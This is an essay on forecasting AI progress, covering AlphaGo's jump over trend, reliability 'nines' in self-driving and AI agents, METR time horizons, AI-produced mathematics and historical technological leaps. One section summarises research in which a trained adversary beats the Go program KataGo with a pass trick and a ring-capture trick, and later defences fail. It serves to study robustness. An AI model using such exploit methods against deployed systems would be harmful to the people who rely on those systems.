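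The progress of another program, Zen, offers a check. The forum member Uberdude reported in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* that Zen beat a 6-dan professional with two extra stones in mid-2016, a first for a commercial program. Zen had needed four in 2012. At that rate, half a stone a year, it would have reached even games with professionals around 2020. But the opponents weren't equally strong, and by 2016 Zen's developers could read DeepMind's paper, so the date without DeepMind may be somewhat later. Overall, it seems more defensible to say that the computer victory came four to seven years ahead of trend than ten or more.

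### How much of the leap was extra resources?

Brundage mainly objected that the old trend described small teams with small computers, so any comparison with AlphaGo should adjust for hardware, data and effort. The public record of computer Go did mix very different machines. The games in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* include a 2014 event played on two-core laptops and the Fan Hui match, in which AlphaGo used 1,202 processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics chips (GPUs).

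DeepMind tested the same program on different amounts of hardware, which makes part of the adjustment possible.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, smallest | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, standard single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, as used against Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, largest | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

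Hardware alone added almost 1,000 points between the smallest version of AlphaGo and the largest, the difference between a strong amateur and a professional. The smallest version was only about one rank above Crazy Stone. Brundage suspected that it might be no better than the newest experimental version of Zen, which had briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly with help from neural networks. On this reading, most of the leap came from a rich company's hardware.

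The same table can also be read as showing that hardware explains less of AlphaGo's lead. More than half of the 1,000 points came from adding a second GPU, probably because a single one could not keep up with the search. Going from two GPUs to 280 added only 430 points. A machine with two GPUs, which many university groups could have afforded, was already 800 points above Crazy Stone. The version that beat Fan Hui was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. Extra hardware accounts for about four fifths of that gap counting from one GPU, but only a third counting from two.

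It's also doubtful that more hardware would have done as much for the older programs. Grace found that doubling the computing power was worth around 100 points, with diminishing returns. At that rate, Crazy Stone would have needed nearly ten doublings, or about 800 times its computing power, to close the 961-point gap to the standard single machine. Thompson and colleagues estimate 246 points for each tenfold increase, which implies about 8,000 times as much. The newer programs seem to get more from each doubling. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a study of an open program modeled on DeepMind's later work, reports about 200 points for doubling the search. If so, hardware and algorithm strengthened each other, and the credit can't be divided exactly between them.

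Facebook's Go program is further evidence that money wasn't enough. Its biggest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the standard AlphaGo machine, and also combined a neural network with tree search. It improved by two or three ranks within months, but reached only a solid 5 dan.

Brundage wondered how much AlphaGo owed to its collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero later became even stronger without them, so such games matter less than they seemed to in 2016. They may still have made the first victory come sooner.

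The amount of effort probably mattered a great deal. Grace had found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs, whereas AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, including experts in computer Go. In an online debate with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano argued that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and that rapid progress was possible because so few people had invested in Go before. This suggests looking for leaps in neglected areas where a large investor might suddenly arrive. But a forecaster in 2014 who knew this would still have had to estimate how likely it was that somebody would make such an investment.

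The leap also grows the longer people wait to try a feasible project. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had needed at chess in 1997, so the project could hardly have succeeded much earlier. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, the same algorithm might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step.

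Brundage's approach also passed a small test. He extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo to the longer thinking time of the Lee match and got a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's own. Since DeepMind was also improving AlphaGo in other ways, he concluded that it had a very good chance of winning.

Some of the leap remains unexplained. Nobody outside DeepMind appears to have run the older programs on equivalent hardware, so the new algorithm's contribution is uncertain by several hundred points. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo contained only a little new technology and still broke the trend. If that's right, counting new ideas would not have predicted the jump. Whether progress was smooth inside DeepMind is a question the same page raises. It may well have been, but this would not have helped anyone outside. After a leap, people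 can nearly always find some group, measure and period that gives a smooth line, but a forecaster needs to know beforehand which line to follow.

### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs' tricks

By 2022 Go programs were far stronger on average than any human, but they had a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult that copy's network to anticipate its replies.

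Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely, so the team attacked the patched program and found a deeper problem. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

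This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to play well above the best human level. When KataGo searched ten million steps for each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. No single Elo rating can describe it, because a 97% win rate against KataGo would place it about 600 points above KataGo, while its other results place it below amateurs. The Elo scale assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, and that assumption fails badly here. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from its games and, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot on KGS. The expert even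 won after giving the bot nine extra stones.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary almost stopped winning. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games at the same strong search setting, using a slightly different version of the trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. The first was the developers' own method after much more training. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

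| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions (December 2023 version) | A new trick, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attack positions (May 2024 version) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
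| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The new ring attack that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 steps. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and new attacks took more computing power to find than earlier ones. But Tseng and colleagues always found one, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program. Human players easily learn to avoid the same traps.

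Unlike ordinary opponents, these attackers could run a copy of the program as often as they liked. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness. KataGo's long record of wins against normal opponents therefore did not reveal it. A program can leap in average strength without becoming reliable, so a forecaster should give each its own date. Go programs were better on average than the best humans by 2017, but in mid-2024 they were still losing to tricks that a novice could learn to avoid.

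## Will other AI work be held up by reliability, as driving was?

A self-driving car that can keep its lane, stop at red lights and avoid other vehicles can handle nearly all driving. Its failures come from rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a street or a mattress falling off a truck. Each kind may occur only once in a million miles, but there are so many kinds that a car regularly encounters some of them.

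If other work has the same structure as driving, AI systems that look impressive in 2026 could still be many years from working without supervision. The delay would depend on how rare failures have to become, how quickly developers can make them that rare, and how long it takes to show that they have succeeded.

### The arithmetic of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point of success but cuts failures tenfold.

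Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress in driving as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In about 2014, he rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car that drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. He now considers a demonstration that works 90% of the time to be only the first nine, and says each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work again. He guessed that Tesla added two or three nines in his five years there.

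It isn't obvious why each nine should take the same amount of work. To meet a one-in-a-million-mile situation ten times, a fleet has to drive about ten million miles, and a situation ten times rarer takes a hundred million. So each nine can take equal work only if the fleet, the simulations or the learning methods keep improving. If the rule does hold and developers put in a steady effort, the failure rate falls by the same percentage every year, which is exponential improvement.

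High reliability also matters in work where nobody can get hurt, because errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an AI agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If it can't correct its mistakes, it completes the whole job correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors also succeeds 90% of the time.

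### Why safety takes so long to prove

American road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel to show that it was at least this safe.

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. A clean record becomes convincing at the 95% level once a fleet with the human death rate would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

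n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The required distance is therefore about three times the average distance between failures. For F = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, assuming nobody dies. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show acceptable rates for those.

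The same formula shows why demonstrations are weak evidence. A single perfect drive (n = 1) shows with 95% confidence only that the car fails on fewer than 95% of its drives.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) sets out the dilemma that companies therefore face. Allowing imperfect cars onto the roads might make them safe sooner and save more lives overall, but public anger after an early crash could halt the industry. Cruise's collapse in 2023 showed that this risk was real, at least for a single company.

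The calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, and that accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Lorenzo Strigini identified both assumptions in a comment quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. In practice, companies change their software, so strictly speaking the old miles were driven by a different system. But companies can also learn from simulations and minor collisions, which provide evidence much faster than deaths do.

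Deployment also makes it faster to prove that the cars are reliable. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years, less than half a percent of the 275 million required. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 33 million miles in California alone, judging by the state regulator's figures on remote assistance. At that rate they would cover the required distance in about two years.

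Showing that an AI is reliable can take much less time for digital work than for driving. It takes about 3,000 flawless attempts to show that an agent fails on fewer than one in a thousand tasks of some kind. A developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel if the tasks run on a computer and a program can score them, whereas 3,000 surgical operations could take years.

### How fast do failures fall?

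The best-known measurements of how quickly AI agents improve come from the research group METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time skilled humans need, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest took a few seconds, such as picking out a certain kind of file by its name. Others took eight hours, such as making a financial testing program run much faster. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks. Twelve leading AI models released between 2019 and 2025 then tried each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve showing how its success rate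 fell as tasks got longer, and found the task length at which that rate was 50%.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). From 2024 it may have doubled faster, about every four or five months.

These tasks were neater than most real work, because each was self-contained and a program could score it. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on neater ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. In a separate test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times. A task that takes a newcomer two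 hours might therefore take an experienced colleague 7 to 24 minutes.

Later in 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and to Tesla's driving system. In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were doubling every two to six months. Agents that operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but they grew at similar rates. This seems to be evidence against the idea that AI stays bad at whatever it is bad at now, though METR warned that published benchmarks may favor areas where progress is likely.

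Tesla's system improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. The estimate is based on the average distance between "disengagements", when the driver takes over from the software. The data came from volunteers who answered surveys or used tracking apps, and they may have turned the system on only where they expected it to work. A disengagement is also much less serious than a crash. The biggest gap in the data is Waymo, which METR thought was probably far ahead of Tesla but which doesn't publish the necessary figures. The 20-month figure is a rough estimate for one company's product and a weak basis for a general law about driving.

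If failures halve with each doubling, a tenfold cut in failures takes 3.3 doublings and a thousandfold cut takes ten, so how long either takes depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | One more nine | Three more nines |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months (Tesla) | 5.5 years | 17 years |
| 7 months (software, 2019–2025) | 1.9 years | 6 years |
| 4 months (software, possible rate from 2024) | 1.1 years | 3.3 years |

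Karpathy's recollection doesn't fit the first row. Two or three nines in five years would mean that failures halved every six to nine months, about as fast as the software horizon was doubling. Karpathy said he wasn't sure of the number, and he may have been thinking of a different kind of failure from the one the volunteers recorded. But if he was roughly right, driving took so long because it needed so many nines, rather than because it improved unusually slowly.

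### A long time horizon is not the same as reliability

The software rows of the table also need correcting, because a time horizon isn't a failure rate. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure a 95% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks are scored wrongly, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

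It is possible to extrapolate, though the answer depends on the shape of the curve. METR's formula for the probability of success on a task of length t, by an agent with a 50% horizon of h, is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where β was about 0.6 on average. Each doubling of h multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A simpler alternative assumes that failure is equally likely at every moment of a task, so that p = 2^(−t/h). For an agent with a horizon of 16 hours, which is about the longest that METR's tasks could measure reliably in 2026, the two formulas give very different results.

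| Required success rate | Longest task, METR's curve | Longest task, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 20 seconds | 83 seconds |

METR's curve fits the measured gap between 50% and 80% better. The last two rows are guesses, since nobody has good data there, but under either formula an agent that can often do two days' work can be trusted unchecked only with very small tasks. Under METR's curve, cutting the odds of failure a thousandfold takes 11 or 12 doublings instead of ten. At four months per doubling, that is just under four years.

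However, failures are more predictable than you could tell from a single percentage. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user can learn which tasks are safe to hand over. Waymo similarly kept its cars to mapped areas and good weather, but it couldn't control what happened on the road there.

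### Is driving a special case?

Paul Christiano argued in 2023, just after losing his bets, that people were drawing too broad a lesson from driving. Driving is unusual among human jobs because it is easy most of the time and the hardest part is avoiding mistakes in rare moments. A driver makes a long series of quick decisions and can't check them before they matter, whereas a software engineer can test, reread and fix code before anyone uses it. Christiano expected a gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" throughout machine learning, and he thought outsiders underestimated it, but he doubted it would usually be as large as in driving.

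Karpathy draws nearly the opposite conclusion about professional software. He considers the possible harm almost unbounded, because a mistake in important code can create a security hole that leaks the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He exempts casual programming, where a failure does little harm. Patel adds that AI agents write code constantly, so even a very low error rate per unit of work could produce errors quickly. If a company runs 1,000 agents that each finish 20 tasks a day, a 99.9% success rate still means 20 failures a day.

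Both describe real kinds of software, which differ in how much harm an error does and whether anyone can find it in time. Tests can show that a web page loads correctly, but they are much less likely to find a security hole that nobody thought to test for. The Go program KataGo played ordinary games for years before an adversarial attack exposed its weakness, and software that faces attackers has the same problem.

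Other experts also expect delays. Rodney Brooks takes the slow arrival of driverless cars as a warning about AI in general. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", also stress the gap between a capable system and a reliable one. But they expect much of the delay to come from organizations changing slowly. That would delay even a perfectly reliable system, so it isn't evidence about how many nines of reliability a task needs.

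In the interview, Patel also objected to the comparison with driving. Much of the decade went into teaching cars to perceive the world and respond sensibly to unfamiliar things. Today's general models already have much of that ability, so bringing AI into a new line of work might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which Waymo can now sometimes do in a few months. Karpathy wasn't sure how much work this would save, since the models are still fallible and have many gaps. Patel's argument seems right about the early part of the work, but it gives less reason to expect the last few nines of reliability to be easy.

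Hardware is another difference, as a reader of Christiano's post pointed out. Developers can improve a language model by making it bigger and running it in a data center, but a car's network has to run on a chip in the car. By the reader's rough estimate, Tesla's chip used about two-thirds of one percent of the battery over ten hours of driving, so a system with a hundred times the computing power would use about two-thirds of the battery. Robots that depend on fast local decisions may face the same limit.

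The table below is a rough comparison of different kinds of work, based on these arguments. The entries are judgments, and jobs within a row vary a lot.

| Work | Cheap to check before it matters? | Can developers simulate it? | Cost of a missed error | Physical contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | No | Partly | Injury or death | Yes |
| Go | Yes, from the final score | Exactly | A lost game | No |
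| Formal mathematical proof | Yes, by computer | Not needed | Usually small | No |
| Routine software | Mostly, with tests | Mostly | Usually small | No |
| Security-critical software | Only partly | Partly | Potentially huge | No |
| Research and design | Only by an expert's judgment | Poorly | Varies | No |
| Factory handling by robots | Often, by inspection | Partly | Damage, sometimes injury | Yes |

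### Mathematics can tolerate a high failure rate

Mathematics in 2026 offers the clearest evidence that AI can do important work without being reliable. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 through 2025. They included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's Claude models.

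The success rate behind such results can be low. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and in October released papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. So the model got results on about 9% of the problems and full solutions to about 6%. A self-driving car that completed only 9% of its trips would be useless, but nobody has to use the failed proofs. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Even if every failed attempt cost as much, the total would be about $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

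This works because checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. About 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One of them, a major step toward the Riemann hypothesis that was superseded by the full proof the following month, had a 199-page paper, but the formal statement of its result was nine lines long. To confirm that the computer has checked the right claim, a mathematician has to read only those nine lines and the definitions they use. Some mathematics is easy to check even without a Lean proof. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI model's solution to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, appeared on a Sunday afternoon in July and had been verified by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

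Checking has to be very good when the success rate is low. Suppose an AI answers every problem and is right 9% of the time. If the checker accepts all the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones, about 9% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If it accepts 10% of the wrong ones, half will be. Lean comes close to a perfect checker for the steps of a proof, and few other fields have anything like it. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs within days of the October release, and noted that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

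A list of successes is weak evidence of reliability unless it also gives the number of attempts. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company said each result cost less than $2,000, but the programmer Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The October release was more useful to forecasters because it gave the number of attempts.

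Extending these results directly to ordinary jobs would be a mistake. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results, though he expected the ideas behind them to become useful eventually. The mathematical results show that difficult intellectual work doesn't have to wait for high reliability, but they don't show how soon AI will be able to work unsupervised where checking takes a lot of effort.

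### Work that needs a human judge

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary employment. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

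Successes rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, but failures fell by only 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. The best agent is still well short of 90% reliability, the first "nine". The rise in successes is better evidence of how quickly AI is improving, while the failure rate shows how far it is from working alone.

The odds of success on the index doubled about every two and a half months over that year. At that pace, an agent would reach 90% in the second half of 2027. But two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and the unsolved projects may be harder than the ones AI can already do.

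Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models a stricter test based on its own staff's work. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) included graphic design and planning a research project. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65% on average.

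*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported scores of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one number, so benchmarks missed a large difference in how well they did this work. None of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

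A model can average 82% without fully completing any task because the score gives partial credit. If a job has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to driving, where one bad turn can spoil a trip, but in these tasks a person can often fix the weak parts.

The kinds of failure matter more for the comparison with mathematics. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better human work. If a model can't tell which of two reports is better, having it write a hundred and pick the best won't help much. A human expert has to do the checking, which is expensive.

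### Robots and physical work

Robotics should resemble driving more closely, since a robot can't undo a movement that breaks something. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, a little better than one nine. If such a robot handled one part a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every two shifts.

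Whether 19 failures are too many depends on the consequences of each one. The factory might manage if the robot can try again or a nearby worker can pick up a dropped part, but not if each failure stops the line or injures someone. A factory can also fence off the robot and keep its surroundings predictable, which a city can't do for a taxi. General-purpose models are less dependable at this kind of work so far. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid.

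The driving record is therefore a better guide to home robots than to factory robots, because homes vary more, contain children and pets, and have no engineer on hand. But a dropped plate is much less serious than a car crash, so even home robots might not need to be as reliable as self-driving cars.

### When is an unreliable system worth using?

The cost of supervision explains much of the difference between driving and other work. Suppose a person takes H hours to do a job alone and c hours to check an AI's attempt. The AI succeeds with probability s, and the person starts again from scratch if it fails. Ignoring the cost of the AI, the expected time is

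c + (1 − s)H

and using the AI saves time whenever c is less than sH. Take a ten-hour freelance project that needs two hours of checking. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, trying the AI first would have raised the expected time to 11.75 hours. At 41.3%, it falls to 7.9 hours. An AI can thus go from wasting a professional's time to saving a fifth of it without reaching a single nine, provided that the check catches the failures.

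In driving, c equals H. A safety driver has to watch the road for the whole trip, so supervision saves no labor however well the car drives. The company saves labor only once it can remove the driver, which requires nearly all the nines at once. Most office work is different because reading a report or testing a program usually takes less time than writing it. Businesses can start using AI there years before it is reliable, and many failures will only waste some effort.

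The problem of nines returns when a business also wants to remove the checker. At a 99% success rate, the ten-hour project takes 2.1 hours, nearly all of it checking. Further improvement saves almost no time until someone is willing to accept the work unread. For work such as security-critical software or medical decisions, reaching that point could take as long as it did for driving, so a forecast for "AI accountants" or "AI programmers" should specify whether anyone still checks their work.

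## How often do technologies leap ahead of trend or stall?

The robotaxi delay and AlphaGo's early win are only two cases, and people remember them because they were surprising. Estimating a base rate requires a larger collection, and AI Impacts compiled one for leaps. Between about 2015 and 2019, its researchers searched the history of technology for abrupt jumps. They finished 21 case studies covering 38 trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

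They counted leaps that were at least ten years ahead of trend, called those at least a hundred years ahead "large", and called a leap "robust" only if it clearly departed from an established trend. When the earlier data are sparse or noisy, a new point can fall decades off the best-fit line and still be weak evidence of a real leap.

AI Impacts found 88 leaps across 20 of the 38 trends. Of these leaps, 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also large. The 14 came from ten events, because one invention can move several trends at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

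| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
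| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one of these leaps. Another five events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust leaps of ten to a hundred years. Grace expects the data to contain many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added more than three to the ten or removed more than three of them.

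### One leap, step by step

A leap can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, as with the 1919 transatlantic flight. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* gives a speed of 18.6 knots for the record-setting steamship *Oregon* in 1884. By 1909 the fastest liner averaged about 26 knots, so the record had risen by about 0.3 knots a year. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a converted bomber at 106 knots. At the old rate, that increase of 80 knots would have taken about 267 years. It took ten years, so the flight was roughly 257 years ahead of the trend.

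AI Impacts' figure of 351 years implies a slower past rate, about 0.22 knots a year. If the liners' speed was growing by a steady percentage (about 1.4% a year over the same period), the flight was only about 94 years ahead and just misses the threshold for a large leap. The flight was more than an ordinary improvement under any of these assumptions, but the exact number of years is only a rough estimate.

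The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a leap only for short messages. It took about 16 hours to send 98 words. At that speed, a 25-word message would have taken about four hours, when the fastest ships needed more than a week. But a 1,400-word letter would have taken about nine and a half days, giving the cable little or no advantage over a ship. *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, by AI Impacts, uses a 140-character message, a length the group admits is somewhat arbitrary. Although the cable set a speed record, it failed within weeks, and lasting telegraph service had to wait another eight years for a replacement.

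Chess programs improved much more evenly. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has them play thousands of games against one another on standard computers and publishes their Elo ratings. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best program's rating never leaped ahead by ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest leap, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. A much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead at about that time, but the association had also just started using faster computers for some programs, so part of the leap came from the hardware.

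### Why 32% is not a base rate

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible leaps, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that AI Impacts also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers then chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. Because of this selection, an ordinary trend presumably has less than a 32% chance of a large, robust leap, although some of the 38 trends covered short periods and may have had leaps that the group didn't find.

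Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't looking for leaps. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had leapt at some time, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called the leaps "big" in 12 cases, which is 24% of the list. He assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8% of the list.

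That assumption held up fairly well. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had investigated eight of the same technologies and found leaps in three, while Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausibly big leaps. But Sempere's ratings are his own impressions from encyclopedia articles, and he suspects that his interest in leaps made him see too many.

Sempere guessed that AI had a 30% chance of being the kind of technology that ever makes a large, robust leap and, if it was, a 2% chance of leaping each year. Together, these give about a 5% chance of a leap in any given decade. He admits that he had no principled method for the adjustment. Still, the calculation shows how the rate of leaps can be high over a technology's whole history but low over the period a forecaster cares about.

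The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of technologies. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in explosive power per weight, but may not have been any cheaper for the same explosive power. The telegraph made short messages much faster, yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no ten-year leap between 1840 and 2015 in the amount of information a link could carry multiplied by the distance. The group has since found errors in that page, but doubts that they affect the conclusion. Penicillin produced no leap ahead of trend in reducing American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling.

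The estimated chance of a leap also depends on whether leaps are counted per year or per data point. Averaged across the trends, a large robust leap came about once in a thousand years, but 1.4% of new data points were leaps of this kind. For a technology that sets a new record every month, the yearly rate gives a 0.1% chance of a leap per year, while the rate per data point gives about 16%. Neither rate can be applied directly to AI. The yearly rate includes long periods when hardly anyone was trying to break the record, and the rate per data point doesn't account for a technology that improves every month having less time to build up a large gap between records.

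Finally, a ten-year threshold is much too high for a field that moves as fast as AI. The time horizon of AI agents doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so a ten-year leap would be 17 doublings, an increase of more than 100,000-fold. A reply to Sempere estimated that a secret project spending $1 trillion on AI, when known projects cost around $100 million, would be slightly less than four years ahead. A leap of two years would upset most current AI forecasts, and AI Impacts' count doesn't measure how common those are.

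The investigation does support some weaker conclusions. Very large leaps happen, so a forecaster shouldn't give them zero probability. An invention's fame is a poor guide to whether it caused one. A leap is also often the start of faster growth. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a leap. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it's right, forecasters who see a leap should be slow to assume that progress will return to the old trend.

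### Technologies that stopped improving

There seems to be no equivalent search for stalls, though AI Impacts' data contain some long ones. Egyptian pyramids grew from 62.5 meters to 146.5 within about a century of Djoser, and then nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. An American spy plane, the SR-71, set the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing by airplane in 1974, and that record still stands.

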